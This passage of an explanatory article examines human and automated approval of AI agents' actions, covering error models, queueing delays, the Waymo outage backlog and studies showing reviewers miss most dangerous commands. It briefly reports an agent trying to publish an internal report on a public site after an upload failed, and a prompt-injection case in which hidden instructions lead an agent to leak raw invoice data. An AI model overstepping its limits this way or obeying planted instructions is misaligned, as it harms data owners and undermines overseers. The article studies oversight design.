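# Human approval of AI decisions in organisations: when central control reduces risk and when it creates new failures

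## What does it mean to make one person approve an AI system's actions?

Human approval of AI decisions means that software proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. It matters mostly for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or sending payments. A chatbot can draft a refund email for someone else to send, but an agent with access to the mail server and the payment system can send the email and pay the refund itself, so a mistake can cost money before anyone has checked the email.

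An organisation that lets AI agents act has to decide who, if anyone, must approve their actions first. One option is to require a single person to approve every action. People disagree about whether this makes the organisation safer, and that disagreement predates AI agents.

### What an approval gate does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. The model picks a step, and ordinary programs called tools carry it out. For example, one tool opens a web page and another runs a command on a server. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

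An approval gate interrupts this loop after the model picks an action and before the software carries it out. The software shows the action to an approver (the person who must say yes before an action goes ahead) and waits. If the approver accepts, the tool runs. If the approver refuses, the software reports the refusal to the model, which may try another route. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

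The approver can be software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would use such an automated approver from August 2026. In one incident inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated approver blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user.

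An approval gate is a design choice, and is weak evidence of how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues make this point by separating an agent's autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without user involvement, from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised. An organisation can limit what an agent can access or what it may do without asking, and an approval gate does only the second.

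The word "approver" also has a narrower use in this literature. Feng and colleagues rank agents from least to most autonomous by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes the approver as someone the agent involves only when it needs permission in specified risk scenarios, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) as someone the agent needs only when it cannot resolve a blocker alone. A person who must agree to every action is also an approver in the ordinary sense, but oversees a much less autonomous agent.

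### An invented firm with one duty engineer

In a hypothetical firm, AI agents propose 24 changes an hour to the servers: restarts, edits to settings, and deletions of old files. One change in 100 is harmful. One duty engineer reviews them all and needs two minutes for each.

Reviewing then takes 48 minutes of every hour, if the proposed changes arrive evenly and nothing else comes up. In an eight-hour shift the engineer reviews 192 changes. About two of them are harmful, and nothing marks which ones.

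The engineer can fail by accepting a harmful change, refusing a sound one, or deciding too late. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes that the engineer refuses. A false refusal is the refusal of a sound change. False refusals also do harm, since refusing a security fix, for example, leaves the hole open. An engineer can do perfectly on one of these measures by giving up on the others. One who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but blocks about 190 sound changes a shift. One who accepts everything unread is right 99 times in 100 and never keeps anyone waiting, but catches no harmful changes.

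A high approval rate also proves little by itself. A flawless reviewer at this firm would approve 99% of requests, so we can't tell whether Claude Code users review carefully from Anthropic's report that they approve 97% of permission prompts. Finding out would require a test that includes known harmful actions among the requests.

### Before, during or after

The check can come at different times, and the difference is clearest when nobody responds. Suppose one of the firm's agents proposes to delete old log files from a server whose disk is nearly full, but it is three in the morning and the duty engineer is away from the screen.

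When an AI agent needs approval before it acts, a request that nobody answers has the same effect as one that is refused. If the agent asks to delete files to free disk space and gets no reply, the files stay, the disk fills and the server stops. But if the agent had picked the wrong folder, the lack of a reply would have saved the firm's data. Requiring approval protects the firm from mistakes the agent might make, but exposes it to whatever harm the action would have prevented.

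Under veto control, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. The engineer gets a notice that the deletion will run in ten minutes. If the engineer doesn't respond, it runs, and either the server keeps running or the data are lost. Sound changes no longer wait for approval, but the engineer has just as much to review. Catching a harmful change still means reading all 24 notices an hour, now each within its ten-minute window. If the engineer falls behind, harmful changes go through, and there is no growing queue, as there would be at an approval gate, to show that reviews are late.

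In review afterwards, people check actions the agent has already taken and correct or reverse them if needed. The deletion has already happened by the time the engineer looks, and if nobody ever looks, the result stands. If there is a backup, the engineer can fix a wrong deletion in a morning. Without one, the engineer can only find out what went wrong. Reviewing afterwards therefore suits actions that people can undo. It also lets the reviewer work at a sensible hour, take related actions together, or check only a sample.

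Real systems mix these kinds of control. According to Anthropic, the Adobe team that maintains the company's pricing and promotional pages runs its agents in Claude Code's auto mode, and its engineers receive finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for someone to merge them. No one approves the individual commands, but a person reviews the finished work. A gate that treats ten minutes of silence as consent is veto control, even if the firm calls it something else.

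### Whether a human decides, and how many

Arguments about approval tend to run two questions together. One is whether a human decides at all. The other is whether the authority sits in one place, which is centralised oversight (one person or office decides for the whole organisation), or in several, which is distributed oversight (several people, usually close to the work, can each decide or stop an action). The invented firm could answer them in any combination:

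| | One place decides for the whole firm | Several places decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person decides** | The duty engineer approves every change | An engineer in each team approves changes to that team's servers |
| **Software decides** | One automated approver screens every change under one set of rules | Each team runs its own automated approver under its own rules |

An objection to one arrangement often doesn't support the one the objector prefers. If people get tired of approving things, spreading the work over five teams helps only to the extent that each person sees fewer requests. Replacing a central engineer who doesn't know the local servers with central software may not help, because the software may lack the same information.

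The same distinction applies to evidence. Claude Code's permission prompts went to whichever developer was running the agent, so approval was spread across many people. Those developers' responses help show whether humans check carefully, but they don't directly show whether one central approver would do better or worse than many local ones.

An organisation can also use different cells for different decisions. Claude Code's automated approver switches to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Different people can also hold the power to approve and the power to stop. The firm might let only the duty engineer approve changes but give every engineer stop authority, the right to halt an activity without asking anyone first.

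### The case for one approver, and the price

A single approver can answer the same request consistently over time and across teams. The approver also sees every team's requests together, and so can spot conflicts between them. Suppose two teams each have an agent that proposes to restart a server, and each server is the other's backup. Either restart is harmless alone, but doing both at once takes the service down. A reviewer who sees only one team's requests cannot notice the conflict.

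Having one approver also makes responsibility clear. When a change goes wrong, everybody knows who agreed to it, so the approver has a reason to look closely beforehand. The approver can also come from outside the teams that want the change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee it. A team close to a deadline, for example, is badly placed to judge its own agent's work.

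However, everything now waits for one person. When requests arrive faster than that person can read them, either the backlog grows or the approver reads less carefully. Repetition also leads to approval fatigue (a loss of attention from approving many routine requests) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking). The approver also relies on what other people and the agents report, and the people closest to the server may know things about it that never get written on the form. If the approver is ill or deceived, the whole organisation loses its check.

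Some of these problems are easier to solve than others. Mitchell and colleagues propose shifts for high-stakes and long-running tasks, so that no single person limits the task and overseers can rest. A rota of duty engineers covers sleep and illness while keeping authority in one office, but the engineer on duty may still not have been told everything relevant to a decision.

The benefits of having one approver depend on that person understanding the requests. Mitchell and colleagues say this requires judging each request as an expert in the task would, following the agent's plan over many steps, and remembering what the agent has already done. An approver who can't do this and simply approves every request is consistent and sees all the requests, but doesn't see how they fit together. The only benefit left is having a named person to blame.

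### Undersea robots and chemical plants

The idea that control comes in degrees goes back to work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote submersibles and their mechanical arms. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. They proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom the human does everything, and at the top the computer acts and need not report. On the middle levels the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves (approval), carries it out unless the human stops it (veto), or carries it out and then informs the human (review afterwards).

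Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on which level to use, but the report was never intended to do that. The scale is also limited here because it describes one human and one computer, so it covers whether a person decides but not which person or how many.

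Five years later, Bainbridge (1983) published the best-known warning about the person in that role. *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent years watching has had little practice at the skills needed in an emergency. Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing, which is why those on manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding.

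Checking the machine's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Not all of this applies to a person who approves AI agents' actions. Bainbridge drew on experiments in which people watching a display where very little happened could not stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour. The invented firm's engineer is under a different kind of strain, with a request every two and a half minutes, though a harmful request arrives only about once in four hours. The engineer can also delay a proposed change to think about it, whereas a plant operator often had to act at once. The point about fading skill applies much more directly, since an engineer who only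 approves server changes no longer gets practice making them.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies partly on developers' own reports and early studies. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

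As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The duty engineer in the example already spends 48 minutes of each hour on reviews, which would leave 12 minutes for this practice.

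## How much error does an approver prevent, and how much delay does the approver add?

A simple model from economics can quantify an approver's errors, and another from queueing theory can quantify the delays.

### Checks in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when everyone in it is fallible. They wrote about projects that a firm or government bureau might undertake, but the model fits any yes-or-no decision. In their "hierarchy", a lower bureau screens every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, which screens them again, so a project needs two acceptances. In their "polyarchy", two firms screen projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other, so it needs only one.

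Suppose each check passes a given action with probability p, and the two checks err independently. In series, both must pass it, which happens with probability p × p, or p². In parallel, the action goes ahead if the first reviewer passes it (probability p), or if the first refuses it and the second passes it (probability (1 − p) × p). These add up to 2p − p², which is p(2 − p). The gap between the two arrangements is

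p(2 − p) − p² = 2p − 2p² = 2p(1 − p).

This is also the probability that the two reviewers disagree. If they agree, the arrangement makes no difference. If they disagree, the action stops in series, where both must approve, and goes ahead in parallel, where one approval is enough.

The gap is positive whenever reviewers are less than certain, for sound and harmful actions alike. Checks in series therefore let fewer harmful actions through and also refuse more sound ones. Suppose that each reviewer at the invented firm passes 95% of sound changes and 20% of harmful ones (these figures are invented too):

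| | Sound changes that go ahead | Harmful changes that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 95% | 20% |
| Two checks in series | 90.25% | 4% |
| Two checks in parallel | 99.75% | 36% |

A second check in series raises the catch rate from 80% to 96%, but nearly doubles false refusals, from 5% to 9.75%.

A firm can accidentally create parallel checks. If the agent can submit a change to an engineer on another team after the duty engineer refuses it, 36% of harmful changes get through, and this rises to 49% if the agent can try three engineers in total.

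Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting either of two reviewers veto a project gives the same result as requiring both to accept it. For an AI agent's actions, this holds only if both reviewers review the action in time to veto it.

### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth having depends on how much damage a harmful change does compared with the benefit of a sound one. The invented firm's agents propose 10,000 changes in about 52 shifts. Of these, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are sound.

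One check stops 80 of the 100 harmful changes, but it also blocks 495 (5%) of the 9,900 sound ones. The check therefore benefits the firm only if the loss from a harmful change is more than about 6.2 times the gain from a sound one (495 ÷ 80).

A second reviewer with the same error rates checks only the changes the first accepted, of which 9,405 are sound and 20 are harmful. The second reviewer stops 16 of the harmful changes and refuses about 470 of the sound ones. The break-even ratio is now 470 ÷ 16, or about 29, because the second reviewer has far fewer harmful changes to catch but nearly as many sound ones to refuse by mistake.

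The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If it falls from 80% to 13.6%, a rate that one study of human reviewers reported, a single check stops only 13.6 harmful changes per 10,000. If the check still refuses 495 sound changes, it refuses about 36 for every harmful one it stops (495 ÷ 13.6), which makes one inattentive reviewer harder to justify than a second attentive one.

These sums treat reviewing as free. To include its cost, let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, c the catch rate, f the false refusal rate, and k the cost of one review as a fraction of the gain from a sound action. A first check pays if a harmful action costs more than

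((1 − h) × f + k) ÷ (h × c)

times that gain. If each review costs 2% of the gain from a sound change, the thresholds rise as follows. The second check's figure counts only the 9,425 changes that reach it.

| | Harmful changes stopped, per 10,000 proposed | Sound changes refused | Break-even ratio, free reviews | Break-even ratio, reviews at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check, 80% catch rate | 80 | 495 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
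| Second identical check | 16 more | 470 more | 29.4 | 41.2 |
| First check, 13.6% catch rate | 13.6 | 495 | 36.4 | 51.1 |

The share of harmful proposals matters as much as the catch rate. With free reviews and the original 80% catch rate, if one change in ten were harmful, the first check would be worthwhile once the loss from a harmful change reached 0.6 times the gain from a sound one. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, the loss would have to reach 62 times the gain. A more reliable agent therefore weakens the case for checking everything, unless its mistakes also become more damaging. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the type of action. The loss from a bad restart may be a few times the gain from a good one, while the loss from deleting the only copy of the customer records could be thousands of times the gain from a routine clean-up.

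The calculation assumes that the firm loses the whole gain from a sound change when the approver refuses it. If the agent can explain the change and resubmit it an hour later, the firm loses less, and the check is worthwhile at a lower ratio.

### What a second reviewer should look at

Sah and Stiglitz also explain their result by supposing that two reviewers judge every project. If the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average, parallel checks are better; if not, series checks are better. At the invented firm, the two reviewers would disagree about roughly 940 sound changes and 32 harmful ones in every 10,000. Accepting these disputed changes is worthwhile as long as the loss from a harmful change is less than about 29 times the gain from a sound one (940 ÷ 32), the same threshold as before.

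So if the loss from a harmful change is less than 29 times that gain, a second reviewer does more good by re-examining the changes the first refused. If the loss is greater, the second reviewer should re-examine the changes the first accepted. That takes much more work, because the first reviewer accepts 9,425 of every 10,000 changes and refuses 575. A firm that requires a second signature on everything takes on this larger workload even when the losses are small enough that re-examining refusals would do more good.

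These results assume that reviewers don't change how strict they are. In the later part of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose. A project must pass both bureaus in the hierarchy, so the best policy is for each to be more lenient. A firm in the polyarchy is stricter, because nobody rechecks what it accepts and some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere. After these adjustments, the hierarchy does not necessarily let fewer bad projects through. Likewise, an engineer who knows that a colleague will check afterwards may pass more than 20% of harmful changes, and the pair will then catch less than the 96% shown in the table.

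### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The 96% also assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent. Their errors are correlated if the second reviewer is more likely than usual to miss a harmful change that the first missed. This could happen if both engineers read the same misleading description from the agent or had the same training.

Suppose the second engineer still accepts 20% of harmful changes overall, but 60% of those that the first engineer has accepted. Of the 20 harmful changes that get past the first engineer, the second now stops 8 instead of 16, so the pair catches 88% of harmful changes. If false refusals remain independent, the second engineer still refuses 470 sound changes, and the break-even ratio for the second check doubles to about 59.

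Suppose each reviewer approves a given kind of action with probability p, and the two verdicts have correlation r. Checks in series then pass the action with probability p² + r × p(1 − p), and the gap between series and parallel shrinks to 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). When r is 1, the second reviewer always agrees with the first, so the second review adds work without changing the outcome. If the same correlation applies to sound and harmful changes, it reduces the second reviewer's additional false refusals and additional catches in the same proportion. The break-even ratio therefore stays at 29 before review costs, but each second review catches fewer harmful changes.

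A single approver for the whole firm tends to miss the same kinds of error for every team. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, argues that concentrating authority makes performance more volatile even when it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose half of the firm's engineers catch 95% of harmful changes and the other half catch 65%. A sole approver picked at random has a catch rate of either 95% or 65%, while five engineers picked at random who divide the requests among them will usually have an average catch rate closer to 80%. This argument applies only if the firm can't tell beforehand who is good at reviewing. If it can, it should prefer its best reviewer, as long as that person has time to handle the requests.

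### How long a request waits

Sah also observes that spending more time on a decision can make errors less likely but reduce the decision's value, because it comes later. The delay is easy to underestimate because most of it is spent waiting for the approver to begin the review.

For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from request to decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours, where μ (mu) is the number of reviews the approver can do in an hour and λ (lambda) is the number of requests that arrive in an hour. The invented firm's engineer takes two minutes per review, so μ is 30. With 24 requests an hour, the average time is 1 ÷ (30 − 24) hours, or ten minutes. Multiplying the average time by the arrival rate gives the number of requests waiting or under review on average.

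| Requests per hour | Minutes of reviewing per hour | Average time to a decision | Requests waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 48 | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 54 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 58 | 1 hour | 29 |

Going from 24 requests an hour to 29 adds about a fifth to the work and makes the average time six times as long. The engineer clears the backlog from busy spells in spare minutes, which fall from 12 an hour to two. At 30 requests an hour or more, there is no stable average. At 36, the backlog grows by about six requests an hour until the rush ends.

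The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one approver takes requests in order without breaks and that nobody withdraws a request. The result is a long-run average, and at 29 requests an hour the queue would need days of continuous running to settle at it. An engineer who starts each shift with nothing pending would therefore see shorter waits.

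Requests wait only because arrivals and review times are irregular. If the 24 requests arrived exactly two and a half minutes apart and each review took exactly two minutes, the approver would answer every request in two minutes. If arrivals were random but each review still took exactly two minutes, the average time to an answer would be six minutes. Real requests may well be less regular than the formula assumes, because one fault can make many agents ask for help at once.

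Some requests also take much longer than the average. Under these assumptions, about 5% take more than half an hour even when 24 arrive an hour, which is nine or ten requests a shift.

An engineer who spends 24 seconds longer on each request to check it more carefully can do only 25 reviews an hour. With 24 requests arriving each hour, the average time to a decision rises from ten minutes to an hour. A second engineer who rechecks every request the first accepts would add about another eight minutes. If the second engineer rechecked only refusals, those few requests would take about two minutes longer and the others would have no added delay.

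Delay also raises the break-even ratio. Suppose a sound change loses 1% of its value for every ten minutes it waits. With free reviews and an 80% catch rate, the first check's threshold rises from 6.2 to 7.4 when 24 requests arrive each hour, and to 13.2 when 29 do. A security fix for a hole attackers are already using would lose value much faster.

### Sharing a queue between approvers

Suppose the firm grows and has two engineers, each with a separate queue of 24 requests an hour. Each request takes ten minutes on average from arrival to decision. If the engineers share one queue instead, the average falls to about 5.6 minutes. With five engineers sharing 120 requests an hour, the average would be about three minutes. A shared queue is faster because no engineer sits idle while requests wait for a colleague.

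This argument supports a central office with several approvers, but not one with a single approver. It also assumes that every approver can judge every request. If each of the five engineers knows only one team's servers, a shared queue sends most requests to someone who doesn't know the server. The firm would save several minutes per request but might catch a smaller share of errors.

Sharing a queue helps when approvers are busy at different times, because idle approvers can take requests from busy ones. It adds no capacity, so if one event triggers approval requests from every team's agents at once, no approver is free to help.

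### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion.

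Waymo's remote staff are not always approvers in the strict sense, because the car can reject their advice. At the dark signals, however, the arrangement worked like an approval gate. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of passenger services, that cars wait at such junctions until somebody answers their request. Some cars that got no answer stayed where they were.

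According to the filing, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Hours of normal running followed by a rapid collapse would be expected if a queue passed its capacity, but Waymo has not published the request and response rates that would confirm this.

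Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that not all of these happened at dark signals, since other drivers and ordinary congestion also held cars up. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in Waymo's filing is the number of stops, not cars.

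*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. City agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait in a queue. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. The agencies warn that their records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the outage itself.

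The backlog of confirmation requests can't explain everything that went wrong. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge Waymo describes, and found a Waymo car in the way. Dispatchers had also begun calling the hotline by about 3 p.m., before the surge. The hotline had already been slow one afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response.

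Waymo already had the shared queue that the theory recommends. The company explained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that remote workers return to a general pool after each request, and that cars normally get an answer within seconds. It bases staffing on past requests by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. About 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is at most 1.4 minutes of attention per car per hour, and less in practice, because workers handle only the kinds of request they are certified for. These figures are for February 2026, and staffing on the day of the outage may have been different.

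Such a pool can have more than enough people on an ordinary day, when cars get confused at different times, and still be overwhelmed when hundreds of cars reach failed traffic lights on the same evening. Waiting cars may also have lengthened the queue by adding to congestion at junctions, which can lead other cars to ask for help. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that waiting has no effect on new requests. However, Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before a person replies, which shortens the queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

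Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the same regulator that its cars completed all their rides that day without interruption. Those cars use driver assistance and have a person at the wheel, so each has its own approver and doesn't have to queue for one, but this is the most expensive way to staff a check.

Official documents do not establish how much the backlog contributed. At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and again cited the surge in requests, but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal published in September, in the proceeding where the state regulator had asked about the stoppages, but it covers permits, exemptions and airports, not the outage. A related California rule, adopted in April, requires companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026,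 *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The deadline does not apply to the cars' own requests for confirmation.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Now it can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer questions, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The effect on safety depends on how many bad crossings the human check used to prevent (the catch rate in the break-even calculation), which Waymo has not published. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-car companies that his staff questioned refused even to say how often people assist their cars.

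The human check can fail. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car stopped, sent a remote worker a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, and waited for the answer. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

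## Do people catch the harmful action when they are asked to approve it?

In the largest experiment on this question so far, most people did not catch the harmful action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was measuring their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

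Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. This is the low catch rate in the break-even calculation above. With this many testers, its margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

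### What the person adds to the software

Anthropic's head-to-head figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the software stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The software alone stopped 89.0%.

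If people's errors were independent of the software's, people would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the software let through, but they refused six. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than one time in 100, so the errors were correlated. The most likely reason is that the commands that got past the software also looked harmless to people.

If the invented firm put an equally inattentive engineer behind equally good software, and one change in 100 were harmful, the engineer would stop one extra harmful change for about every 17,500 changes the agents propose. At 192 proposals a shift, that is about one every 91 shifts. This calculation assumes that the engineer still reads everything. An engineer who saw only the few requests that the software flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

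### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic sells the software that performed better, and it published the results to explain why it was making that software the default. It also didn't report how often either side refused harmless actions in the experiment, so the comparison covers only how well each side caught harmful ones.

The testers were not working on their own systems either. Someone who approved a destructive command in a practice environment may have read it and decided there was nothing to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the results could understate or overstate how often people catch harmful actions in real work.

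The experiment also used only commands that could be recognised as dangerous from their text alone. This favoured Anthropic's software, which was built to block irreversible and destructive actions. People should do better relative to the software when the danger depends on something it doesn't know, such as when a restart would interrupt a customer demonstration. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

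### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The experiment is better evidence for this than the approval rate, because harmful requests are so rare that the rate barely changes when reviewers catch far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer at the invented firm refuses 2% of sound changes. If the engineer catches 80% of harmful changes, the overall approval rate is 97.2%. If the engineer catches only 13.6%, the approval rate is 97.9%.

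An approval rate limits how many harmful requests people can be catching. If they refuse 3% of requests and more than 3% are harmful, they must be approving some harmful ones.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests they will object to some things, but it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions, because people also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted. A plan also comes once per task, and the user can judge it against what they asked for. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A developer who has already argued over the plan has some reason to approve the individual steps without checking them closely.

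Many users have also stopped receiving some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules are very broad, and 43% of users had exempted programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore excludes many actions that the users most tired of prompts no longer review.

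*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

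A developer who stops approving actions could still check them later, but few seem to. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of the developers it covered logged or audited what their agents did. Most also found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload had fallen.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would count as severe. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated approver.

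Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two arrangements were equally safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each arrangement has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve severe harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones in both groups, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Automated sessions could well attract more flags, since they tend to run longer and so contain more that looks odd. Anthropic did not publish the numbers that would rule this out.

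Users also chose their own mode. The automated approver would look safer than it is if they turned it on mainly for routine work, but the true gap could be wider than reported if they used it for long and ambitious tasks. The figures are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

### Pilots who had to give consent

Fatigue and carelessness can't explain every case in which people fail to catch a harmful action. In aviation, an approval gate is called "management by consent". Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents. In every descent, air traffic control gave instructions that led to a conflict. Some instructions contained incompatible goals. Others were sound, but the aircraft's automation was going to carry them out inappropriately.

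The pilots often missed the conflict and so approved actions they should have stopped, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why pilots can miss extra actions by the automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent. A pilot who doesn't know this has no reason to check anything beyond the runway change. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that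 showed an error still missed it, because the display was cluttered with similar numbers.

These professional pilots flew only eight descents, whereas the testers saw a hundred or so prompts, and every descent contained something to find, so giving the pilots fewer requests to approve would not have helped much. An agent's command creates the same difficulty whenever it does what the user asked and also does something else.

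### Harm that the request doesn't show

An AI agent's request for approval may not contain the information the approver needs to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the approver can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

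Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The volunteers fell into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
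| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

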